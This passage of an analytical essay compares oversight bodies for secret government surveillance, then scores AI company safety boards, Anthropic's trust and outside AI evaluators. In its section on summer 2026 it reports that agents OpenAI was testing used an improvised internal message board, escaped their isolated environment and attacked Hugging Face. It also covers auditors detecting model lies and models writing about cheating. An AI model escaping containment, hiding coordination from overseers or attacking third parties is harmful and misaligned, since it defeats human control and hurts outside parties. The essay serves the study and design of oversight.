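| British judicial commissioners, 2023 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear: few refusals |
| Axon's ethics board, 2019–22 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Some: one feature delayed, one project paused |
| Google's council, 2019 | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Little |
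| Meta's Oversight Board, individual posts | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Clear, in a narrow area |
| Meta's Oversight Board, policy changes, 2025 | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | None on the main changes |

### What the successes have in common

In all six clear cases, the overseer had a veto and at least partial access. But the FISA court also had a veto when it approved the surveillance of Carter Page, and Congress had one when Section 702 lapsed. A veto over an agency's rules also doesn't ensure that the agency follows them. The ACLU's *Government Releases New Court Opinions Highlighting Further Abuse of Warrantless FISA Surveillance* describes court opinions that list many violations of court-ordered rules, including the use of Section 702 against a sitting state judge.

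Four overseers had some effect without a veto: the Senate committee in its interrogation study, PCLOB in 2014, the inspector general and Axon's board. All four got at least some of their criticism to the public. The three that had no veto and did not publish changed nothing that outsiders can see. Publication doesn't guarantee results, though, as DeepMind's reviewers found.

Job security for overseers is as common in failed oversight as in successful oversight. The president couldn't fire the members of the Gang of Four, for example, but they still couldn't do anything useful with their briefing.

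Adversarial counsel appears in only three rows, two of them clear successes. The counsel may not explain those successes, because judges tend to appoint amici when a request raises a hard legal question, which is also when the government is most likely to lose. The inspector general scores "no" on this feature even though his job is to look for faults, so the feature probably matters more for bodies that rule on requests than for those that investigate.

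### Features that need a partner

Overseers need access to the facts to use a veto well. The two phone records rows come closest to an experiment, because the court had the same powers in 2008 and 2009 and heard no opposing lawyer in either year. The main change was that the government admitted its descriptions had been wrong, and Walton then restricted the program. Nobody made a similar admission while the Page orders were in force, so the judges had no reason to use their veto. Access without a veto is also not enough. The Senate's staff read the CIA's cables in detail but had no power to stop an interrogation.

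This pairing matters less when the dispute is purely legal. In January 2025 the judge could see from the government's own papers that the FBI's technique didn't meet the statute's requirements.

Reviewers need both secure positions and the freedom to publish. The dismissals at PCLOB and Google's takeover of the Streams team both cut short the work of reviewers who had been free to publish. By contrast, the senators who knew that Clapper's answer was wrong had secure seats but couldn't tell anyone.

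The pollution audits in Gujarat also suggest that reports are more truthful when the institution can't replace the person writing them. These audits are not in the table because they didn't involve secret work.

### How far to trust the table

Nine of the 23 rows concern one court working under one set of statutes, so the rows are not 23 independent tests. A quirk of that court could easily look like a general rule.

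Most of these cases also became public through scandals, lawsuits and leaks, so the table leaves out advisers who quietly talk an agency out of a bad idea. Sinnar (2015), in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, points out that even the people in the meetings may not be able to say what such an adviser changed, and that the adviser may have political reasons not to take credit. Refusals are easy to count, so the table probably makes vetoes look more effective than they are and advisers less so.

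The scoring involves judgment too. Someone could reasonably call Axon's effect "little" because public anger might have stopped the drone anyway. The finding about vetoes would hold after a few changes like that, but one clear success without a veto would show that a veto isn't always necessary. Sinnar describes one. For several years the FBI used "exigent letters" to get customer records from phone companies on doubtful legal grounds. The Justice Department's inspector general had no veto, but he had good access and could publish his findings. The FBI stopped the practice after he published a report on it.

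An overseer seems to have two ways to constrain an institution. It can refuse a request when it knows the relevant facts, or it can investigate, publish its findings and keep its job long enough for someone else to act. The second is slower and depends on whether anyone outside the institution cares.

### Leaks and expiry dates

A skeptic could say that overseers take credit for changes that come mostly from leaks. The history fits this fairly well. In Democracy Journal, the law professor Margo Schlanger writes that the opening for reform after Snowden had only one precedent, in the mid-1970s, which also followed exposure. Leaks can help in court as well. The Intercept (2025) describes how a man named Hasbajrami pleaded guilty to terrorism-related charges, which seemed to have settled his case by January 2013. Snowden's disclosures reopened it, and a court eventually ruled that the Fourth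 Amendment applies to FBI searches for Americans' messages.

But none of the six clear cases in the table needed a leak. The government itself told the court about the NSA's problems in 2009 and 2011, and TIB refused the 159 requests during its ordinary work. Leaks seem to matter most when the president or Congress has to change a whole program, because only public pressure will make them act. Leaks are a poor explanation for why a judge refuses a particular request.

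The case for expiry dates is stronger. Congress banned the bulk collection of phone records one day after Section 215 lapsed. Before Section 702 was due to expire in December 2017, The Century Foundation published an essay calling the date an opportunity to rein in surveillance. Congress renewed the law a few weeks late and added the record-keeping rule that the amici used against the FBI later in 2018. The FISA court's power over Section 702 also depends partly on an expiry date, because the government needs a new approval every year.

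An expiry date forces a decision but doesn't give anyone the information needed to make it. Congress also extended Section 215 in 2011, when almost no voters knew about the phone records. An expiry date is best treated as a veto available on a schedule. Like any other veto, it requires access to information, and Congress can weaken it by letting old orders continue past the date, as it did with Section 702.

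### Where the scholars disagree

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who worked in President Bush's Justice Department, is the most optimistic. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that committees, government lawyers, courts and the media have placed thousands of barely visible constraints on the presidency and made it unusually accountable. His evidence includes Bush's counterterrorism policies. According to an article from Harvard Law School, the administration had revised many of them by 2008 to satisfy critics in Congress and the courts, which helps explain why Obama kept so many.

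According to a review by the Federation of American Scientists (2012), everyone Goldsmith spoke to, from officials to activists, believed they were on the losing side. He calls the result "a harmonious system of mutual frustration." The frustration seems real, but it is weak evidence that the system is balanced, because people who are winning also complain.

In *Stochastic Constraint*, Katyal (2013) accepts that these watchers restrain presidents but objects that they mostly do so after the president has acted. A president who acts first can set the terms of the later argument, and the public's reaction depends on leaks and on his popularity. Katyal prefers the example of Abraham Lincoln, who suspended the right to challenge detention in court in 1861 but called Congress into session and promised to accept its decision. In the short post *Katyal's Review of Power and Constraint in Harvard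 Law Review*, Goldsmith (2013) said that each man had accused the other of misunderstanding the separation of powers, and concluded that at least one of them was wrong.

Katyal seems to be right about timing, since the phone records program and the CIA's interrogations both ran for years before outside criticism had much effect. Goldsmith better explains how the phone program ended, since ending it took a leaker, reporters, a board, a court and Congress.

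*Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger 2013) describes offices inside an agency whose job is to make it care about something that gets in the way of its main mission. Schlanger led one of them, the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), from 2010 to 2012. These offices join working groups, review drafts, investigate complaints and report to Congress, but they usually can't overrule anyone. Such an office can become powerless, or its staff can come to think like the rest of the agency. Schlanger argues that avoiding both depends on outside support, such as from Congress, courts or advocacy groups.

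Adrian Vermeule, reviewing her work for Jotwell, was struck by how much these offices achieve just by being present. Officials have limited attention and often neglect people's rights because nobody raised the subject. But he conceded that such offices may be helpless against deliberate abuse.

Shirin Sinnar is more doubtful. She compared the DHS office, the Justice Department's inspector general and PCLOB on eight features, including how their leaders get and lose their jobs, who clears their testimony and whether they can issue subpoenas. She found that security officials often know what a program does to people's rights and want it anyway. An inside adviser who objects too strongly stops getting invited to meetings. She thinks reviewers who can go to Congress and the public have a better chance of changing policy.

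Sinnar's *Protecting Rights from Within* examines five national security reviews by inspectors general, and her view of their work is restrained. The stronger reviews revealed a great deal and improved procedures, but they mostly brought no remedy for victims, no consequences for senior officials and no significant limits on what agencies could choose to do.

Both kinds of overseer have recently lost staff or access. *Denouncing Into the Void* (Cuéllar Torres, Horan and Isacson, 2026) reports that on 21 March 2025 the administration fired hundreds of employees from Schlanger's old office and two others at DHS. The government then planned to rebuild the offices at a fraction of their former size while facing a lawsuit from immigrants' rights groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Homeland Oversight Teams to Return with Tiny Staff in Trump Plan* (2025). The lawsuit gave the offices some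 outside support, though not much. The department's inspector general, who is closer to Sinnar's outside reviewer, told Congress that DHS had revoked or denied his office's access to at least eight databases, according to Public Citizen. Sinnar's case for outside reviewers is sound only if they keep their access and their jobs.

Schlanger also has a deeper objection to counting violations and refusals. In Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, she argues that hundreds of people check whether surveillance is lawful, while very few ask whether it is a good idea. She found that only two of more than a dozen offices doing compliance or civil liberties work had a policy role, PCLOB and a small office at the NSA. She adds that a court's approval makes a program look legitimate, which makes political change harder. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer, replied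 in Just Security's *The Surveillance State's Legalism Isn't About Morals, It's About Manipulating the Rules* that the real trouble is officials who bend the rules.

The phone records program supports both of them. The government interpreted "relevant" so broadly that it covered everyone's calls, as Granick would expect. But PCLOB did some of its most useful work by asking whether the program had ever helped, which a compliance check would have missed. Anyone using the table should therefore ask whether the overseer is allowed to question the program itself.

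In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that technology companies, local governments and foreign allies can stand in for the public. They have expertise and the government needs their help, so they can ask for better evidence or challenge an operation without leaking anything. She admits that they see only a small part of what is secret, may hold back to protect a contract or a relationship, and have influence only while the government needs their cooperation. The last limit is serious because a court can order a company to cooperate, as the FISA court ordered Yahoo to do in 2008.

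Deeks has since turned to AI inside secret agencies, which she calls a "double black box." *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) explains that the outer box is the usual secrecy and the inner one is a system whose workings people can't readily follow. Access to documents may not be enough to oversee such a system, because there may be no record of why it picked a particular person. An overseer would need technical staff who can run tests on it.

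### A scoring procedure

The same method works for a body that isn't in the table:

1. Choose one decision or power to judge. Meta's board has a veto over posts and none over policy, so a single score for the whole board would mislead.
2. Give each of the five features 0 for "no," 1 for "partly" and 2 for "yes." A power that exists on paper but that nobody has used against the institution's wishes gets at most 1.
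3. Think of a fact the institution would like to hide, and work out how the overseer would learn it, what it could then do, and whether it would survive doing so. If any of these has no good answer, that is a fatal gap, whatever the total.
4. Look for a real change that the institution resisted. A good example counts for more than the score.
5. Ask a second person to score the body separately, and discuss any feature on which the two scores differ.

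The total is useful mainly as a summary. Eight rows in the table score five out of ten, but their results range from none to clear. The FISA court scored eight in the 2015 dispute over FBI searches, which changed little, but only five in 2009, when it restricted the phone records program.

Suppose a country creates a Port Intelligence Panel to approve a customs agency's requests to read private messages. Its members are retired judges with single ten-year terms. A full-time advocate argues against every request and can appeal. The panel can refuse any request, and it publishes its rulings within 60 days. It has used all these powers against the agency, so it gets 2 on each of four features. But the panel and the advocate see only a two-page summary that the agency writes and have no right to see more, so access gets 0 and the total is 8 out of 10.

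Now the agency asks to read the messages of a shipping clerk. Its file contains a tip that she smuggles weapons and a later note that the informant made it up. The summary it gives the panel and the advocate mentions only the tip. The advocate argues that one tip is thin evidence, the panel approves the request after a proper debate, and the published ruling repeats the false tip. An inspector with no veto and no advocate would get a lower total score, but if she could open the file, she might find the note in an afternoon.

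The fix is small in this case because the panel has nearly everything it needs except the file. Adding a second advocate or lengthening terms would not help the clerk.

### What strong oversight costs

Institutions complain most about the delays oversight causes, sometimes with good reason, but the complaint can also be an excuse. When DHS closed its three oversight offices, a spokesperson said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement "by adding bureaucratic hurdles," according to Democracy Forward. A fair test is to ask which operations were delayed and by how many days.

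Leaks are harder to measure. Deeks grants that sharing secrets more widely gives foreign hackers more targets. In 2020 she knew of no high-profile leak by the companies, local governments and allies she studied. That is mildly reassuring, but an overseer with direct access to an agency's records would hold far more secrets that could leak.

Overseers may also come to share the institution's outlook. Sinnar found that the DHS civil rights office had used some of its community meetings, which were meant for hearing concerns about rights, to promote the department's counterterrorism goals. PCLOB is an independent board, but after its harsh first report in 2014, its chairman worried that the agencies would stop listening to its advice. Sinnar suggests this worry may have made the second report milder, although the board may simply have had a higher opinion of the program it was reviewing.

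Some of the remedies conflict. Long terms protect overseers and let them learn the subject, but also give them years to make friends at the agency. One compromise is to give members long terms and regularly bring in some new staff from outside the intelligence world, who will ask about things everyone else has stopped noticing.

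## Judging the safety boards of AI companies

In November 2023, OpenAI's board of directors had stronger formal powers than most of the bodies in the table. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and its directors owed their duty to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Investors had no vote. The directors could dismiss the chief executive at any time, and only they could remove a director.

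### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal just before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them stood to lose money, because a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, might have collapsed without Altman. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return,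 and three of the four directors lost their seats.

A law firm's review in March 2024 found that OpenAI's directors had acted within their authority when they fired Sam Altman, although it also found that his conduct had not required his removal. No court overruled the directors, but they couldn't run an AI company without its researchers or Microsoft's computers.

Perhaps the directors just used their power badly. Sutskever had given the others a 52-page memo of complaints about Altman, but the staff didn't see it, so they had little reason to side with the board. Publishing some of the evidence might have changed some minds, though it would have been less persuasive to people who were about to sell their shares.

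### The safety board that Microsoft bypassed

OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

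According to the journalist Keach Hagey, an OpenAI director heard about the test from an employee, after a long board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. The test was small, and outsiders know of no serious harm from it. But a company with a large commercial interest in the model had skipped the approval step, and the directors found out by chance. A safety board needs a way to notice a release that nobody has submitted to it, such as a log of which models are running and who can use them.

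### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's main safety overseer is now the Safety and Security Committee, formed in 2024. The Decoder lists four members from that year. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, is the chair. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora and had voted to dismiss Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the NSA; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined in September 2026.

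In October 2025, OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a stated public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change, and they agreed not to in return for a list of promises. On safety, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

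- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The chair stays off the company's board but can attend all its meetings, and receives whatever information its directors receive about safety.
- When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
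- The nonprofit must warn the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition that had opposed the change, calls the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal. The resulting agreement is also much stronger than what Axon or Google gave their ethics councils, because somebody outside the company can enforce it. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

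The attorney general still depends on OpenAI for facts. According to the memorandum, he is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI told him. He and OpenAI can also agree to change the memorandum's terms. One observer told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes so it could sell its shares to the public at a good price.

The nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors is weaker than it sounds, because the two boards have nearly the same members. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, had to be off the company's board within a year. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Christiano's appointment met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The nonprofit's other nine directors sit on both boards, so they would have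 to vote on removing themselves.

The same site lists financial conflicts that emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. D'Angelo, for example, held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Someone who oversees a company's safety decisions would ideally have no stake in its suppliers, though the shares don't show that D'Angelo would be lenient about a dangerous model.

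### Two delays

The best evidence that the committee constrains OpenAI comes from Kolter's testimony in the same lawsuit in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," and many other times when the committee's requests for more information had held up a release. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging in a review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement.

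The delays are probably a real constraint, since the models came out later than they otherwise would have, but we don't know how large a constraint. The public learned of the delays only because Musk sued, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether it changed anything in them. A month's delay that led to a new safeguard would matter much more than two days spent waiting for a missing test result. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the delays barely affected the company.

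Outsiders also can't tell what the committee's approval right covers. OpenAI had to give the attorney general the contract that defines this right, but it has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain points out that the company has never explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision.

### The summer of 2026

The scope of that contract matters because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs what OpenAI's staff knew and when:

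| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start using an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advise that stopping the test is "not required." |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after a repair. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports the attack. |
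| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before 16 July. If it did and let the tests continue, it showed poor judgment. If it hadn't heard, its access was poor. The chair has the right to see whatever the company's directors see, but that would not have helped unless someone had told the directors. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

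The committee's members have other jobs, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for them full-time. OpenAI may have assigned people without announcing it. The memorandum obliges the company to supply the staff that the nonprofit reasonably requires, and lets the nonprofit's board decide if the two disagree about the amount. A committee without enough staff could therefore ask for more, and outsiders should check whether it has asked.

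The release of OpenAI's model Astra in early September was another test. OpenAI had preliminarily judged that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. In its safety framework, last revised in April 2025, OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, because the framework didn't yet set out safeguards for such models. OpenAI promised a revision in August and described the precautions it was taking meanwhile. TechCrunch, in a story that Сизов (2026) summarized in Ukrainian, reported that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's and that Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents. Perhaps the committee asked for major changes before it let Astra go out, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or simply approved the release.

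Christiano's appointment is a hopeful sign about who gets chosen. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. A company that wanted only a friendly committee would probably not have picked him. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results," but the committee has so far given outsiders little that they can verify.

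### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an overseer further from day-to-day decisions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors, who supervise the managers. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

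When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it said that the Trust's job, apart from choosing directors, is to advise the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing with securities regulators gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can't stop a release. If they thought the company reckless, they would have to replace directors and hope that the new ones would overrule or replace the chief executive. That could work against a slow decline in standards, but it would take too long to stop an imminent launch.

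The Trust has chosen several directors, but it has been slow to fill all of its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists who held each seat in early October. Shareholders had filled three of the seven seats, including those of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela. The Trust had apparently filled another three. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. With three directors from each side, the chief executive could normally break a tie. So for more than four months the Trust lacked the majority it was entitled to. The trustees may have been looking carefully for a good candidate, and there may have been no close votes, but the delay shows how a power to appoint directors can lapse without anybody taking it away.

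### Who can overrule the Trust

Critics have worried for years that the Trust could be dissolved if it did anything unpopular. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or change it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. In June 2026, Fortune reported on a paper that described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation contained no such rule, so loops inferred that the rule was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic still had not published in October.

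Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports, and the filing for that sale describes a new distribution of votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains the parts that matter here:

| Share | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Class T, a single share | The Trust | Elects a majority of the board, with no expiry date |
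| Class F, a single share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Class A | The public, staff and founders | At most 49.9% of the vote, however many shares exist |

Employees also get a special class of share that votes on certain protections. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

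If that reading is right, the Trust is fairly safe from outside investors who want faster profits, but much less safe from management and staff acting together, the combination that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023. Anthropic's founders could reasonably reply that they set up the Trust voluntarily and have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so they have less reason than most executives to put money first. But the Trust's purpose is to protect the mission if the founders turn out to be wrong.

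The trustees' backgrounds also affect what they are likely to notice. In October they were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A trustee can choose a sensible director without understanding a model's internals, but she might need help to recognize that the director has been too easily reassured.

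As far as is publicly known, the Trust has never made Anthropic do something its managers opposed. This is only weak evidence that the Trust is powerless, since a director the trustees chose might have changed a decision in private. The evidence doesn't justify calling the Trust theater, but Anthropic can't yet cite it as a proven restraint either.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other companies disclose much less. *How to design an AI ethics board*, a 2023 paper by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, gives DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee as a working example. The committee oversaw the company's human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind has since described internal councils on responsibility and on the safety of very advanced AI. They consist mainly of its own executives and researchers, and the company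 doesn't seem to have published any case of a council refusing a release.

Meta's Oversight Board has no say over the company's AI models. Neither Meta nor xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears to have published a charter for a safety board independent of management. Both companies may have useful internal reviews, but outsiders have nothing to score.

### Scores for the bodies that can be scored

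This table uses the same features as the earlier one, and a dash again means that there is too little public evidence.

| Body | Access | Adversarial counsel | Publication | Veto | Tenure | Observed constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, November 2023 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | None that lasted: staff and Microsoft reversed the dismissal |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board | – | – | No | Partly | – | Unknown, and Microsoft bypassed it at least once |
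| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2026 | Partly | – | No | Yes | Partly | Some: two formal delays of unknown length |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2026 | – | – | No | No | Partly | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind's internal councils | – | – | No | – | – | Unknown |

The 2023 board gets six out of ten, the highest total here, but it lasted less than a week after using its main power. Its formal tenure was secure, but that gives a board little protection if everyone the company needs can leave at once. Anyone scoring an AI company's board should also ask what the staff and the largest supplier of computing power would do if the board said no. Employees' shares, their loyalty to the chief executive and rival job offers affect what the staff would do.

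### When findings are legally privileged

Some companies sell AI to armies, police forces and spy agencies, where the public can see even less. One draft framework for such contracts proposes a seven-person review body: four from the company's AI research division, two from the unit that sells to governments, and one independent expert. The body would check contracts against two limits. The AI could not select and attack targets without appropriate human control, and it could not use bulk data to build profiles of people who aren't already under investigation.

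The body could delay a sensitive contract for ten business days, with a possible ten-day extension, and then report to the chief scientist, but it couldn't forbid any contract. If the chief executive overrode a finding that a contract broke the limits, the override would be counted in a yearly report to the company's AI staff.

A company lawyer would attend the body's discussions to bring them under attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep confidential legal advice out of court. The framework presents this as an advantage because a person harmed by the AI couldn't force the company to hand over the findings, while the company could choose to release them in its own defense.

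Suppose the body reviews 40 contracts, approves 37 and objects to three, and the chief executive overrides two of the objections. Staff learn that there were two overrides, but the public learns nothing unless someone sues and the company decides to show the court how carefully it reviewed one of the approved contracts. The company therefore has full control over what is published.

Legal privilege might be weaker in practice than the framework assumes. American courts generally don't treat a business decision as legal advice just because a lawyer was in the room. A company that deliberately discloses part of its privileged material may also have to disclose the rest on the same subject, if fairness requires it. But an outsider would need a lawsuit to find out whether either limit applies to a particular company's records.

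The design is clever in making the staff its audience, because employees have had more success than most official overseers in changing AI companies' plans. The company would also have to give employees 30 days' notice before changing or dissolving the body, and disclose any outstanding findings against it. A better version would keep the lawyers' advice privileged and have the body write a separate short finding on each contract. The company would have to publish each finding after a delay, with the classified details removed.

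### The case for looking from inside

The usual argument for advisers is that they hear about plans early and candidly. That argument is even stronger for bodies inside an AI company. An internal committee can see a model months before an outside tester does, read staff messages and ask the engineers what worries them. Schuett and colleagues call the decision to deploy a model a decisive moment, and an internal board can be present for it without negotiating access.

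Kolter's account supports part of this argument, because the committee asked its questions before release and delayed some models. The Hugging Face attack is harder to fit. OpenAI's own responders noticed suspicious activity in June, but the company didn't realize what its models had done until the victim published a report. An overseer inside a company can see a problem early, but only if someone is looking for it.

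Schuett and colleagues also warn that an internal board can make things worse if other teams start relying on it and check less carefully themselves. They note that part-time directors depend on what management tells them, a problem the FISA court and the Senate committee also had.

The companies could test their claim with records they already have. For each major model, a safety body could publish a short account some months after release, covering:

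- when it first saw the results of dangerous-capability tests, and when any outside evaluator did
- what it asked for, and whether staff had already planned to do it
- how many days it delayed the release, and what changed in the model or its safeguards
- which incidents it discovered itself, which ones staff reported to it, and which ones it learned about from the news

Little of this would help a competitor or a hacker if it were published six months late. For OpenAI, the most useful entry would be when the committee first heard about the agents' message board. If it heard in May or June, that would support the claim that insiders see problems early, but it would also raise the question of why the tests continued. If it heard after 16 July, it would have found out no sooner than anyone who read Hugging Face's announcement.

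## Judging outside evaluators and auditors of AI

The most detailed independent account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face comes from three outside researchers. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and the third was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them into its offices for six days, and they published a 91-page report in August 2026. The safety boards inside AI companies have published nothing similar about the attack. But outside evaluators can examine only what the company agrees to share, so readers need to know the terms of their access before judging their findings.

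### Five grades of access

An AI model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. An evaluator can ask the model questions, or study the weights and the activity they produce when the model runs. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but customers often see only a summary of it. An evaluator can also learn things from the company's documents and staff that no test of the model would reveal.

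| What the evaluator gets | Claims she can test | Claims she can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | Whether customers can get a harmful answer; whether the model treats two groups differently | What the model could do without its filters; what unreleased models do |
| A version without safeguards | How much dangerous knowledge or skill the model has | How well the public version's safeguards work |
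| The model's reasoning records | Whether the model wrote about cheating or suspected a test | Anything the model didn't write down |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether the activity inside the model fits the answer it gave | How the company uses the model |
| Company documents and staff | Whether the company followed its safety policy; who knew about a problem and when | What the model can actually do |

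Suppose a company says its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. An evaluator with ordinary access can disprove this by getting one dangerous answer. If she gets only refusals, she can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is blocked by a filter that a cleverer user might get past. She could find out by testing a version without safeguards. But if the company says it stopped a test as soon as staff noticed a problem, questioning the model won't help, and she needs to see the staff's messages.

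An evaluator can have a high level of access without having the lower levels. The team at OpenAI read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, but could not query the model behind most of the attack.

The time evaluators get also matters, especially in tests for dangerous abilities, because an evaluator with two days may miss an ability she would have found in two weeks. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a classification by Charnock and colleagues (2026) that covers how long evaluators get, whether they receive training data and safety information, and how far they can see into the model.

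### What more access buys

Companies have reason to resist deeper access, since outsiders can use even ordinary queries to copy a model or extract its training data. Goyal and colleagues therefore measured how much deeper access helps auditors. They varied three resources together: access to the model's internals, data (the number of questions an auditor may ask) and compute (the size of the program that analyzes the answers). In their experiments, a small neural network served as the auditor.

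The researchers vary the auditor's level of access ℓ, number of queries n and network size p. For each combination, they try several auditor designs and keep the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). They then connect combinations with equal scores to form contour lines, as on a map. If an auditor can stay on a line by giving up some access and making more queries, one resource can replace the other. If the line runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the score.

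They tried this on three tasks:

- When the auditor estimated how differently a model treats two groups, data and compute mattered more than access.
- When the auditor had to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access was decisive. The layers nearest the input helped most.
- When the auditor had to detect lies by language models, the first step inside the model was crucial and extra data and compute helped modestly. For kinds of lies the auditor hadn't trained on, deeper access didn't always help, but more compute did.

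Some simple arithmetic shows why data matters so much for the first task. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, a gap of ten percentage points. If an auditor tests n applicants from each group and compares the averages, the standard error of her estimate is √(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n), or about 0.7/√n. With 50 applicants per group, that is about ten points, as large as the gap itself. With 200 it falls to five points, and with 5,000 to one. Seeing the model's internals would do little to help, because her main problem is that she has tested too few applicants. (The simulated auditors were more sophisticated than this and had only 4 to 100 queries per estimate.)

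More queries are much less useful against a dishonest developer. If an auditor asks for one applicant's result and a bank reports another applicant's "approved" instead, the answer looks normal, and any number of answers swapped this way would too. The model's internal activity could reveal the swap, because it would reflect the applicant whose details were actually entered.

A company that won't share its weights could therefore reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but an auditor checking for faked answers should refuse that offer. The exact trade-offs between queries and access to weights probably won't carry over to the leading models. The first two tasks used small classifiers the researchers had trained themselves, and the third used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. The scores are also a lower bound, since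 a better-designed auditor might do more with the same resources.

### A proposal for real audits

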